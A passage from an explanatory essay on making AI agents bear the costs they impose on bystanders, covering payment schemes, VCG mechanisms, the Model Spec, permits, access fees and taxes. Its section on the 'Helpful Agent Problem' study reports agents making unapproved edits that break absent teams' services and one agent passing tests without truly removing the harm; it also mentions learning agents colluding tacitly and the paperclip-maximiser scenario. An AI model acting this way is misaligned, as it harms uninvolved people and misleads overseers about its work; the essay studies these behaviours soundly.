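The harmed party doesn't know this figure at first, so it has to search for it. Suppose the reservation site guesses that the figure is below 32 cents. It offers 16 cents, and the agent sends 50 requests. When the site offers 8 cents, the agent goes back to 100, and at 12 cents it sends 50 again. Each round halves the remaining range, so the site soon finds that the figure is about 10 cents. The site has to keep each offer in place for many searches because the agent also needs time to learn which choice pays better.

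In the second phase, the harmed party uses these payments to steer the agent and learns which actions are worth paying for. If each payment just covers what the agent gives up, the harmed party keeps the rest of any improvement, so whatever is best for the harmed party is also best for the two of them together. The paper proves that the average loss compared with the best outcome shrinks towards zero over time if the agent learns well enough and every situation comes up often enough.

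This is Coase's bargaining, with trial and error in place of negotiation. It depends on the agent responding honestly to each offer. An agent could otherwise turn down 12 cents in the hope of getting 16, and the site would overpay. The paper's assumption about how the agent learns rules this out. The model also has only one harmed party. Suppose the agent needed 20 cents to cut its requests. The site would refuse because it would save only 15 cents in server costs, even though the site and its users together would save 60.

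A simulation in the paper compares an agent's behaviour with and without payments. The agent has to reach a goal and can choose among three actions. The fast action causes heavy pollution and the slow action causes less. The third action, a detour, takes the agent extra time but reduces the pollution that has built up. Pollution harms another party at every step and again at the end, while the agent's only objective is to arrive quickly.

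Without payments, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, so pollution kept building up and the combined reward was low. The researcher then added a payment for taking the detour and kept it the same in every situation. The agent learned to take the detour early in each run. Pollution at the end of the run fell, and the combined reward rose significantly.

The result shows that even a crude payment can help a learning agent avoid pollution. But the researcher set the payment to match the agent's cost of taking the detour, which the harmed party is supposed to discover in the first phase. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether the harmed party can find the right payment.

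### Objectives written in words

Developers of language-model agents train the model to behave in certain ways and describe that behaviour in documents. The operator and principal then add instructions in ordinary language. How much weight the agent gives to bystanders depends on how the model interprets all of this, so developers can't set that weight just by adding a term to a formula when they deploy the agent.

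OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An earlier version from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others".

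A firm boundary works like an infinite weight, since no benefit to the principal justifies crossing it. Accounting for foreseeable consequences is closer to a finite weight, but its size is left unspecified. Ninety cents' worth of delay, spread over everyone on a website, is foreseeable but far from serious. Sending 50 requests or 100 could reasonably count as following the rule.

Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the new Spec, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It explains that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view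 of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

Giving models a large weight on other people's welfare raises a reasonable concern, because someone has to decide what counts as a cost. An agent that refused to book flights because of their carbon emissions would impose its developer's answer to a disputed question on every traveller who used it. The concern is weaker for server load, since few travellers would defend slowing down a website for 20 cents' worth of extra choice.

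Examples in such a document can help a model learn where to draw the line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Spec similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The booking agent's case is difficult because its principal gains a little and many strangers lose a little.

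Written rules also describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Testing is therefore needed to find out how much weight a model gives to bystanders.

### Telling an agent that harm will cost it points

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested whether a penalty stated in words makes language-model agents more careful. Two agents, Alice and Bob, worked on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each could edit only the files it owned and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. Alice then needed a change to one of Bob's files, and Bob could make it for her without approval, which the researchers call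 a favour.

Other teams' services also depended on the shared files, but those teams had no agent present to object. In some tasks, which the researchers call traps, the obvious way to help Alice broke another team's service, but a more careful change could help her without breaking anything. For example, Alice's service might need to fetch 1,000 records at a time when a shared setting limits everyone to 100. Bob could raise the limit for everyone or add a separate setting for Alice. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the other team's tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass.

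The agents earned 10 points for each test their own work passed. Bob therefore gained nothing from helping Alice, and at first neither agent lost anything by harming the absent teams. Across four models, 43.7 per cent of favours in trap tasks were harmful. Depending on the practice tasks, the share ranged from 42.5 to 75.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 0 to 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which often found the safer change. Every model received the same instructions, so most of this difference must come from the models.

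The practice tasks also mattered. Without any penalty, the harmful share for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 49.7 per cent after two safe practice tasks, but seeing the reviewer reject harmful changes in two trap tasks halved it to 25.0 per cent.

The researchers then tried three changes with GPT-6 Luna, using only trap tasks. The first penalized both agents 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, the same number they earned for passing a test of their own. This is a weight of 1 if a test is worth as much to one team as to another. The second gave the agents feedback from automatic tests before the next task, showing which of the other teams' tests had failed and which files had caused the failures. The third also identified the exact piece of code responsible.

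| Condition (200 tasks each) | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmful share | Harmless favours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 43.9% | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% | 107 |
| Feedback on tests and files | 165 | 42 | 25.5% | 123 |
| Feedback with the exact cause | 174 | 36 | 20.7% | 138 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages. The penalty cut harmful favours in half, from 68 to 34. Feedback with the exact cause cut them almost as far, to 36, and agents did 31 more harmless favours than under the penalty. Each condition had only 20 runs of ten tasks, so the small differences between the three treatments may be due to chance, but the drop from the first row is much larger.

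It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself, because agents in that condition also received a running record of the points they had lost, which told them when they had done harm. The feedback conditions also gave agents more than information, because the researchers told them to take the other teams' failures into account when planning. A cleaner test would state the penalty once and give no further information.

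The agents also didn't respond to points as the formula assumes. GPT-6 Luna still did favours in 70.5 per cent of tasks when the penalty applied. An owner that cared only about its score would have refused them all, because a favour could lose it points but never earn any. The penalty seems to have worked partly by showing the agents what the researchers wanted, so doubling it might not double its effect.

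Some of the lost favours would have been harmless. In one task, an owner without the penalty made a single service keep its logs longer and left everyone else's setting alone. With the penalty, the owner expressed approval of the same change but didn't make it, and the requester kept asking a reviewer who never replied.

A stricter rule had a much larger effect of this kind. In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents not to make any change that their own task didn't need. This stopped all favours and the harm that came with them, but Alice could no longer get the changes she depended on. Choudhury and colleagues also describe a middle course that they did not test, in which an agent may help with someone else's task if a reliable check shows that nobody else will be worse off. That would suit shared code, where a harmless alternative often exists, but it would stop the booking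 agent from sending even one request, because every request leaves other people at least slightly worse off.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent passed the tests without clearly removing the harm. A service needed a larger share of a message queue, which passes work between services. Without the penalty, the agent raised that service's share from 2 units to 6 and left the total capacity at 1,200 messages a second, so every unit carried less. With the penalty, it also raised the capacity to 1,680, which kept each unit at 120, and the other teams' tests passed. But the agent had only changed a number in a file, and nothing showed that anyone had added the servers to match. If nobody had, the other teams would have lost as much in practice as they did without the penalty.

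The penalty also covered only harm that the absent teams' tests could detect. The agents would have lost no points for a change that slowed those teams' services or exposed their customers' data without failing a test.

### When the principal can choose a selfish agent

Even a well-chosen weight helps only if people use the agent that has it. Suppose two operators offer booking agents at the same price per request. The first agent gives other people's costs a weight of 1 and sends 50 requests, while the second gives them no weight and sends 100. The traveller nets 70 cents with the first and 80 with the second. If travellers notice the difference, they will choose the second agent and bring back the tragedy of the commons.

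The considerate operator could cut its price to keep its customers, but it would have to make up the 10-cent difference. That is the entire computing bill for 50 requests, so it would have to give the search away. It would need another source of income to do this for long.

Some travellers may prefer a considerate agent anyway, just as some shoppers pay more for products that do less damage. They would need a way to check the operator's claim, because the benefit goes to strangers and a traveller sees only the room the agent found. Sites could also reward considerate agents with faster service or a higher request limit. If faster service spared a traveller a delay they would pay more than 10 cents to avoid, even a selfish traveller would do better with the considerate agent.

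Tests that measure only loyalty make it harder to put the cost to others into an agent's objective. An operator that wanted a high score on Li and Shi's benchmark would have a reason to lower the weight its agent gives to everyone else. A test that reported the cost to others alongside the principal's gain would let buyers and sites see what each agent gave up and for whom. HarvestBench does part of this by measuring how much fuel an agent uses to spare animals.

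A developer whose model powers many competing agents can do more than any single operator, because it can train all of them to give the same weight to costs imposed on others. The operators would then compete on price and quality, and none would gain an advantage by ignoring those costs. But operators could still switch to another developer's model or retrain an open one, so the shared weight lasts only as long as every widely used model has a similar one.

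## Making agents pay what their presence costs the others

A considerate agent loses customers to a selfish one, so it would help to have a rule that gives good results even when every agent is selfish. The best-known rule of this kind is the VCG mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The people affected report the harm themselves, so no authority has to know it in advance.

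*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets the rule out in three steps. Everyone taking part reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them. The rule picks the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the difference its presence makes to the others:

*payment = the most the others could have had without this participant − what the others get from the chosen outcome*

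In the booking example, suppose the traveller's agent, the site and a group representing the site's other users all take part and report honestly.

| Reported value (US dollars) | 0 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent: principal's gain minus computing | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Site | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Users' group | 0 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0 | **0.10** | −0.40 |

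The rule sets the number of requests at 50. Without the agent there would be no requests, and the site and its users would lose nothing. With the agent they lose 60 cents in total, so the agent pays 60 cents and keeps 10 of its 70 cents. The site and the users' group pay nothing, because the number would still be 50 if either stayed away. The agent's bill equals the Pigouvian charge for 50 requests, but here the price came from the participants' reports.

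### Why a false report doesn't pay

An agent's report affects which outcome the rule picks but not the bill for that outcome, which depends only on what the others reported. If the agent claims that 100 requests are worth $2, the rule picks 100 and bills it $1.20 for something worth 80 cents. If it claims that no search is worth more than 50 cents, the rule picks no requests and the traveller misses a 10-cent gain.

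After paying, each participant is left with the total value to everyone minus an amount it can't influence. It therefore does best by reporting honestly, because an honest report leads the rule to the outcome with the highest total.

The users' group also gains nothing by exaggerating the damage. Suppose it claims that 50 requests would cost it 60 cents, when they would really cost it 45. The rule then allows no requests. The agent and the site could together have gained 55 cents from 50 requests, so the group has to pay 55 cents to avoid a loss of 45. With an ordinary complaint to a website, there is no charge for exaggerating.

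### Agents that act over time

Ng and colleagues extend the rule to agents that learn from rewards and make many decisions. At each step, every agent reports a value for each combination of actions the group could take. The mechanism picks the combination with the highest total reported value, the environment responds, and each agent receives a reward and a bill. Each agent tries to maximise its rewards minus its bills over the period it plans for.

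The hard part is deciding what an agent should report when an action changes later choices. Ng and colleagues imagine a factory that makes one unit of a product at each step and has enough material for two units. Each unit spoils unless someone uses it immediately. Three agents each want one unit. Two of them, who value it at 100 and 80, are at the factory, and the third, who values it at 60, is one step away.

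The best plan serves the first two agents, in either order, for a total value of 180. But suppose every agent reports its full value for all three choices, because it could still get a unit at the next step. All three choices then have the same total, and the mechanism may assign the first unit to the agent that hasn't arrived. That unit spoils, and the agent that values a unit at 80 gets none.

Ng and colleagues therefore have each agent report the reward it expects from then on, minus the bills it expects at later steps:

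| Report at the first step | First agent served | Second agent served | Third agent served |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First agent (values a unit at 100) | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Second agent (80) | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Third agent (60) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | **120** | **120** | 20 |

The first agent reports a value of 40 for waiting while the second is served, because it would get the next unit but have to pay 60 for keeping it from the third agent. The mechanism serves either of the first two agents now and the other at the next step. Each pays 60, so the first agent ends up with 40 and the second with 20, regardless of the order.

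If the reports left out future bills, agents would again have an incentive to lie. The agent served first would pay nothing and the agent served second would pay 60. The second agent could claim that going first was worth 81, break the tie and save 60.

### What honest reporting depends on

The proof that honesty is each agent's best strategy in this protocol assumes that every agent knows how the environment responds to each action and can work out its future bills. It also assumes that the other agents are honest. The guarantee is therefore weaker than for a single decision, where honesty is best whatever the others report.

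A separate result shows that nobody loses by taking part, but it applies only when every reported value is zero or higher. The site and its users have only losses to report, so it doesn't cover them.

Agents that have to learn their values can't meet the first assumption. Ng and colleagues replace the exact values with estimates from experience, and an agent may see only its own results and bills. They warn that honesty is harder to secure among agents that are still learning, even in the long run. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) studies a simpler version, in which customers such as advertisers have to learn over repeated rounds what their purchases are worth to them.

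The learning agents can still settle into a stable pattern, where none would gain much by changing only its own reports, but only if each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Their reports in that pattern may be dishonest, or the pattern may be worse for the group than another stable one.

The mechanism can do the learning instead. It then has to estimate how the others would have done without each agent, which takes a period of experimenting, and the agents all have to plan equally far ahead. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) studies how to learn such a mechanism from existing data, so that a live site would not have to run the experiments.

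### Do language models report honestly?

Language models don't always bid their true value, even in the second-price auction, the simplest VCG mechanism. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the bidder who would otherwise have won it, so each bidder does best to bid its true value.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two models from Meta's Llama family. The bidder that valued the item most, at 90, won every time. With Llama 4 Scout it bid 90 in all 30 auctions, but with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only whether the right bidder won would not reveal this difference between the models.

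In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested older models on items worth up to $49 to each bidder. On average, GPT-4o bid $3.30 too little and Google's Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too little. When the researchers instead raised the price gradually and asked each bidder whether to stay in or leave, the average error fell to 50 cents for GPT-4o and 30 cents for Gemma 3, although the rule for who wins and what they pay was the same.

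Newer models did better but could still misread the payment rule. GPT-5 always bid its exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too, until the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its bids then differed from its value by $8.70 on average. In 145 of its written plans, it worked out the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids.

These errors matter for measuring external costs because each bill is calculated from other people's reports. If the runner-up bids $5 too little, the winner's bill understates the runner-up's loss by $5.

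*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that VCG fails for language-model agents because their preferences change with the prompt. It argues that for any payment scheme, some set of prompts makes lying better than honesty for at least one agent. But under VCG, lying can beat honesty only if the agent judges the outcome by values other than those defined as its true ones. Rewording an agent's instructions doesn't change what a traveller gains from a hotel search. If the wording changes the agent's report, the agent has misreported its principal's value, and the principal bears the loss. The theorem also shows only that such prompts exist, and Zhu and colleagues' results better indicate how much wording matters in practice.

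### The paperclip maximiser

Ng and colleagues also apply their protocol to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They argue that the mechanism would eventually stop production, because each additional paperclip brings the system less reward, while other agents gain more from stopping production as it threatens their welfare. Once stopping is worth more to the others than continuing is to the system, the mechanism selects stopping.

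The first force disappears if the system can tamper with its own rewards, and Ng and colleagues assume that other controls prevent this. They also accept that the argument fails if one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's. Most importantly, they concede that nobody can impose the mechanism on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose. The thought experiment is frightening because nobody can stop the system, but the protocol assumes that the system takes only the actions the mechanism picks. A reservation site comes closer to meeting that assumption because it can refuse requests.

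### People who send no report

VCG charges agents only for the losses that others report. If the factory's third agent had lost its connection, the other two would have received the same units and paid nothing instead of 60 each. If the disconnected agent had valued a unit at 90, the second unit would also have gone to an agent that valued it at only 80.

This is a serious problem for measuring external costs, because third parties are by definition outside the transaction. If neither the reservation site nor its users report, the rule picks 100 requests and the agent pays nothing. If only the site reports, the agent pays 15 cents instead of 60. The rule still picks 50 requests, but partly by luck, since it would pick 100 if each request cost the site 0.1 cents instead of 0.3.

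One solution is to give the absent people a representative. Ng and colleagues note that a multi-agent model can include a shared resource as an agent that takes no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. The reservation site could run a similar program on behalf of its users. It would measure waiting times, convert them into money and report a loss of 0.9 cents per request.

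A program that applies a fixed formula won't misreport strategically, but the formula can still be wrong. Somebody has to choose the value of an hour and decide whose hours count, which is the same problem of estimating harm that the authority faced. VCG deters the person who writes the formula from exaggerating only if that person also pays the representative's charges.

The representative may well have to pay. Suppose it speaks for both the site and its users. Without it, the agent would send 100 requests and gain 80 cents, but with it the agent sends 50 and gains 70 cents. The rule therefore charges the representative the 10 cents the agent loses, even though the people it represents have already lost 60 cents.

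Ng and colleagues describe the same oddity in a sale between two people, where the standard payment rule can make an owner pay to keep something they already own. One of their remedies sets the payments so that neither side pays if there is no trade. In the booking example, this effectively gives the site and its users a right to receive no requests. The agent still pays 60 cents, but the representative now receives 70, so somebody has to supply the other 10. Calculating the payments therefore requires first settling Coase's question of who holds the right.

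An authority can also account for harm to people who aren't bidding by setting a minimum price. In *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024), a government sells permits to firms through VCG and sets each firm a minimum price to account for externalities. Firms still do best by bidding honestly. If the reservation site set a minimum of 60 cents for each block of 50 requests, the agent would buy the first block, worth 70 cents to it, and refuse the second, worth 10 cents. But the minimum price is in effect a Pigouvian charge, so setting it requires the same estimate of the harm.

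### Capping the harm and trading permits

An authority can instead limit the total harm by issuing a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and letting agents trade them. The people harmed don't have to report anything, and the permits go to whoever gains most from using them.

Ng and colleagues simulated this with two oil refineries. Each can make up to 100 million litres of fuel a day and earns 20 cents a litre before paying for pollution. The second refinery emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first at the same output. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the refineries' profits before any payment for pollution, minus $190 of harm for each ton emitted.

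| Rule | Fuel per day (million litres) | Emissions per day (tons) | Profit minus harm per day (US$ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No price or limit | 200 | 302,664 | −17.5 |
| Charge of $190 a ton | 113 | about 28,000 | **17.4** |
| 15,000 permits | 97 | 15,000 | 16.6 |

The permits cut emissions by 95 per cent without anyone setting a price. But if a ton does $190 of harm, the cap is too strict and costs about $700,000 a day compared with the charge. Trading can set the price of a permit, but somebody still has to choose how many to issue, and a good choice depends on how much harm each ton does.

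The simulated authority sold the permits in five second-price auctions a day, with 3,000 permits in each. When each refinery bid the full extra profit it could make from the next batch, the authority collected $11.2 million, or about $750 a permit. The refineries then learned how to bid, using three different rewards.

Refineries rewarded for their own profit drove the average permit price down to about $100. This may partly reflect ordinary foresight, since winning one batch changes the value of the next and bidding full value each time is no longer the best strategy. Refineries rewarded for their joint profit learned to take turns winning, and the price fell to zero. They exchanged no messages and could see only how many permits each had won. When each refinery was rewarded for its own profit minus its rival's, the price settled around $550. In one run with this reward, a single refinery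 bought all 15,000 permits and total output fell to 62 million litres.

The cap held whichever reward the refineries had, so collusion didn't increase the pollution, but it took away the money that the authority could have used to compensate people for the remaining harm.

The reservation site could cap requests by selling 50,000 permits a day, each good for one request, to 1,000 travellers' agents. A traveller with an unusual search could buy permits from one who found a room quickly. But the permits would be valid at any time of day, and a request does more harm when the site is busy. The site would need separate permits for busy periods, and it would have to block agents without a permit.

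*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes that companies hold tradable allowances for the computing they use to run AI models, in order to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Computing is a poor measure of the harm an agent does to a website, because a short program can flood a site with requests while using very little computing.

Bornstein and Bedi also describe two ways existing pollution schemes give out free permits, and agents' operators would face the same choice. Under grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fixed share of its past emissions. At a share of 90 per cent, an operator that sent a million requests last year would get 900,000 permits, so the heaviest users would receive the most. Under benchmarking, permits depend on output and a standard of efficiency, such as 50 requests for each completed booking. This rewards efficient agents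 but doesn't fix the total number of permits, which grows with the number of bookings.

Under the second proposal, by Larsen and others, countries would cap the production of robots and computing capacity, sell tradable permits to build them, and share the revenue among their citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likens this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but notes that it is harder to evade because companies have to pay before they build. Bystanders would receive money even if they never filed a claim, although someone who suffered a large loss would get no more than anyone else.

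### Collusion among those who report

Collusion can change how much harm happens under VCG, but not under a cap. Suppose the site and the users' group each falsely claim that 50 requests would cost it $1. VCG then allows no requests. Neither pays, because the other's false claim alone would have blocked the search. Together they avoid 60 cents of harm and deprive the traveller of a 70-cent gain. If only one of them had lied, lying would have left it 10 cents worse off.

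One company can do the same if it can register as two participants. The rule therefore depends on knowing who is behind each report, and websites often can't tell who is behind the agents that visit them.

### Where the money goes

Passing the agent's 60 cents on to the site and its users can undo their incentive to report honestly. Suppose the users' group receives whatever the agent pays for the group's loss. If the group reports a loss of 50 cents instead of 45, the rule still picks 50 requests, and the group gains 5 cents by lying. The money has to go to someone whose report didn't affect the amount, which is a problem when the people harmed are the ones reporting.

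*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes an alternative, the AGV rule, whose payments always add up to zero. The rule charges or pays each participant the amount by which its report changes the others' expected value, and the others receive or pay that amount in equal shares. If the agent's report lowers the others' expected value by 60 cents, and their own reports change nothing, the agent pays 60 cents and the site and the users' group receive 30 each. The site then gets twice its 15-cent loss, while the users get only two-thirds of their 45-cent loss. Reporting honestly is also a participant's best choice only on average, and only if the others are honest.

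Ng and colleagues adapt another rule, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which keeps all payments among the participants and resists collusion. The payments depend on how each report changes what the organiser had expected the others to receive. An honest participant's expected result is then fixed, even if all the others lie together. But the organiser has to know how the environment works, or learn it from data, and estimate every participant's values before the reports arrive. A site that could do this for its users would already know most of what it needs to set a Pigouvian charge.

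## Fees, taxes and liability imposed from outside the agent

A site that can estimate what each request costs other people can charge for requests directly, without an auction. A government can tax the companies behind agents, and a court can make somebody pay after harm has occurred. These instruments change what an agent's actions cost its principal or operator without changing the agent's objective.

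| Instrument | What triggers the payment | Who sets the amount | Who receives the money | Relation to measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for repetitive data | Writing to a shared database | Whoever designs the agents' market | Not specified | An algorithm estimates the harm from each entry |
| Access price | A request to a website | The site's owner | The site's owner | None required |
| Tax on data centres' electricity | Using power | A legislature | The government | Follows power use, whatever the agent does with it |
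| Certification | Seeking protected access to a platform | A certifier sets a risk limit | Nobody receives a charge for harm | The provider must bring estimated risk below the limit |
| Damages | Harm that has occurred | A court | The person who sues | The loss that person proves |

### Fees for clutter and for each interaction

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a fee for agents that fill a shared vector database with repetitive material. A vector database stores text so that a program can search it by meaning, and agents often consult one before they answer a question. If one agent adds many near-copies of existing entries, every other agent's searches become less accurate and use more computing.

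Under the proposal, a program compares each new entry with verified entries when the agent submits it. An entry that is 95 per cent redundant incurs a high fee, and new information that others can verify incurs a low one. The researchers give no formula, but a simple version would be:

*fee = redundant share of the entry × number of later searches × extra cost per search*

Suppose agents share a database of hotel descriptions, and a wholly redundant entry adds 0.01 cents to the cost of each of the next 1,000 searches, for a total harm of 10 cents. Under a fee proportional to redundancy, an agent would pay 9.5 cents to add an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and 1 cent to add one that is 10 per cent redundant.

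Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even useful. For example, a second guest's report of bedbugs repeats the first, but it is more useful to travellers than a new description of the curtains. They conclude that using the fee more widely would require a separate way of estimating the value of information for each kind of problem. Information also needs to be verified, because a program that checks only for similarity would count an invented fact as new.

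They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on the taxes that economists such as James Tobin proposed to discourage rapid financial trading. When each interaction costs almost nothing, an agent can wear down a seller with thousands of offers, query a service constantly or probe it for weaknesses. A tax too small to notice on one message would make these tactics expensive. The researchers don't set a rate, and say only that such taxes carry risks and downsides.

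A flat tax ignores congestion. In the earlier queueing example, a request cost visitors 0.1 cents' worth of time when the server was quiet and 1.6 cents' worth when it was nearly full. A constant tax of 0.9 cents would discourage nearly harmless requests at quiet times and charge too little at the busiest times. Tomašev and colleagues also describe automatic safeguards that raise transaction costs for unusually fast agents or markets. A tax that varied in this way could match the harm more closely.

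### Paid access and agent wallets

Websites can already charge some automated visitors. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* describes an early system for charging AI crawlers, in which a site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, describes a broader product the company announced in summer 2026, which will let owners charge any caller for a page, a dataset or a software service.

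The system uses x402, an open standard for payments within ordinary web traffic. When an agent requests something that isn't free, the site replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and sends the request again with proof of payment, and a separate service checks the proof before the site fulfills the request. The buyer needs no account and pays the seller directly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar.

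Owners will be able to vary the price with the request. The company's examples include an upload service that charges 0.1 cents plus 1 cent per megabyte, and image generation at up to $2 depending on the computing used. Prices like these would be harder to avoid by combining many small requests into one large one. But they are based on what the owner provides, and the system doesn't require the owner to estimate the delay to other users.

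At the end of September 2026, the Gateway was in closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers, and Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). There is therefore little experience yet of how agents respond to such prices.

Agents also need a way to pay. Cloudflare announced wallets for them on 4 August (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a main wallet for the account holder and separate virtual wallets for agents. The account holder can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. Agents can optionally show sellers a name linked to the account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that account holders could only reserve these names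 at first. It also reports that the spending controls check only individual payments, so the application has to evaluate sequences of payments.

Those controls protect the principal's money. If each request costs the principal 0.1 cents, a $10 allowance covers 10,000 requests. At 1.2 cents per request, the figure from the booking example, those requests would cost other people $120.

### Why an access price is not a Pigouvian charge

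A site's owner can choose any price, but only some prices lead the booking agent to make the best number of requests.

| Invented booking example (US dollars) | 0.1 cents a request | 1.2 cents a request | 2 cents a request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traveller's net gain from 50 requests | 0.65 | **0.10** | −0.30 |
| Traveller's net gain from 100 requests | **0.70** | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| Requests the agent makes | 100 | 50 | 0 |
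| Site's income minus server cost | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cost of delay to other users | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Total value to everyone | −0.40 | **0.10** | 0 |

If the fee is 0.1 cents per request, the agent still makes 100 requests, and the site doesn't even recover its server costs. If the fee is 1.2 cents, which equals the external cost, the agent makes 50. If it is 2 cents, the agent makes none, and the traveller loses a booking that was worth 10 cents more than its total cost to everyone.

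The owner may prefer a price that is too high. Suppose half of all travellers would pay at most 70 cents for 50 requests, like the one in the example, and the other half would pay $2 because their trips are expensive. Nobody wants more than 50 requests at the prices the site is considering. At just under 1.4 cents a request, both kinds of traveller search, and the site earns about $1.10 after server costs from each pair of travellers, one of each kind. At 4 cents, only the traveller with the expensive trip searches, but the site earns $1.85 per pair, even though the search it turned away was worth its full cost.

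A site that earns commission on agents' bookings may charge too little, because it loses some bookings when people give up on a slow page but loses nothing when they wait and book anyway.

The money may also go to the wrong people. At 1.2 cents a request, the site makes a 45-cent surplus while its other users lose 45 cents' worth of time. The site could spend the surplus on making pages faster, but is not obliged to.

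Payments can sometimes reduce the harm more cheaply than a price per request. According to Cloudflare's chief executive, OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Its crawler can then skip unchanged pages. Sites may also charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting. The explanation could help a site choose a response that uses fewer resources, such as a stored copy.

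### Taxes on AI companies

A tax can reach companies that a website can't bill, but it is usually based on something less directly related to the harm. Faivre and Cen's survey of AI taxes covers several recent American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

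Sanders's proposal would raise money without pricing any particular harm, since a one-time tax doesn't depend on what a company's agents do next. A corrective tax has to depend on the harmful activity, and Faivre and Cen explain why AI's harms make this difficult:

| Harm | Why the cost can fall on others | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water use | People near data centres bear costs while many AI users live elsewhere | AI is hard to separate from other computing, and the harm depends on local supplies |
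| False or unreliable content | Readers and institutions spend time checking it | The harm is spread out and hard to trace to one output |
| Loss of privacy | A company gains from data while the person it describes bears the risk | The harm may stay hidden until someone leaks or misuses the data |
| Cyberattacks | Victims pay for the damage and for better defences | Nobody knows in advance which capabilities attackers will use |
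| Catastrophic risk | The danger extends to everyone, including future generations | Estimates of its probability and size are speculative |

Some losses to third parties are only partly external costs. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres. When bills rise because more buyers compete for the same power, much of the increase is a transfer from households to electricity producers. New power lines that households pay for and data centres use are a real cost. Faivre and Cen treat both as signs of an externality, but a corrective tax should include only the real cost.

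Ohio's regulator has adopted a rule that requires large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This discourages them from reserving power they won't need and leaving other customers to pay for the equipment. A tax on electricity use would not have the same effect, because a company that reserved too much and used little would pay little.

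Faivre and Cen don't regard replacing workers with AI as an externality in itself, but they argue that widespread replacement can affect others besides the firm and its workers. For example, a government may collect less payroll tax while spending more on unemployment benefits.

None of these taxes would do much to reduce crowding on a website. In the booking example, the agent's computing costs 0.2 cents a request. A tax would have to more than double that bill before the agent stopped making the second fifty requests. The same tax would also fall on an agent that summarised its owner's files and never contacted a website.

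Companies can respond to a tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something else or raising their prices. Higher prices can reduce the harm if they lead customers to use the service less. Switching helps only if the replacement is less harmful, and a company that moves its computing to another country may avoid the tax without changing anything else. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use, and closer to the developer when producing or releasing a system is itself dangerous.

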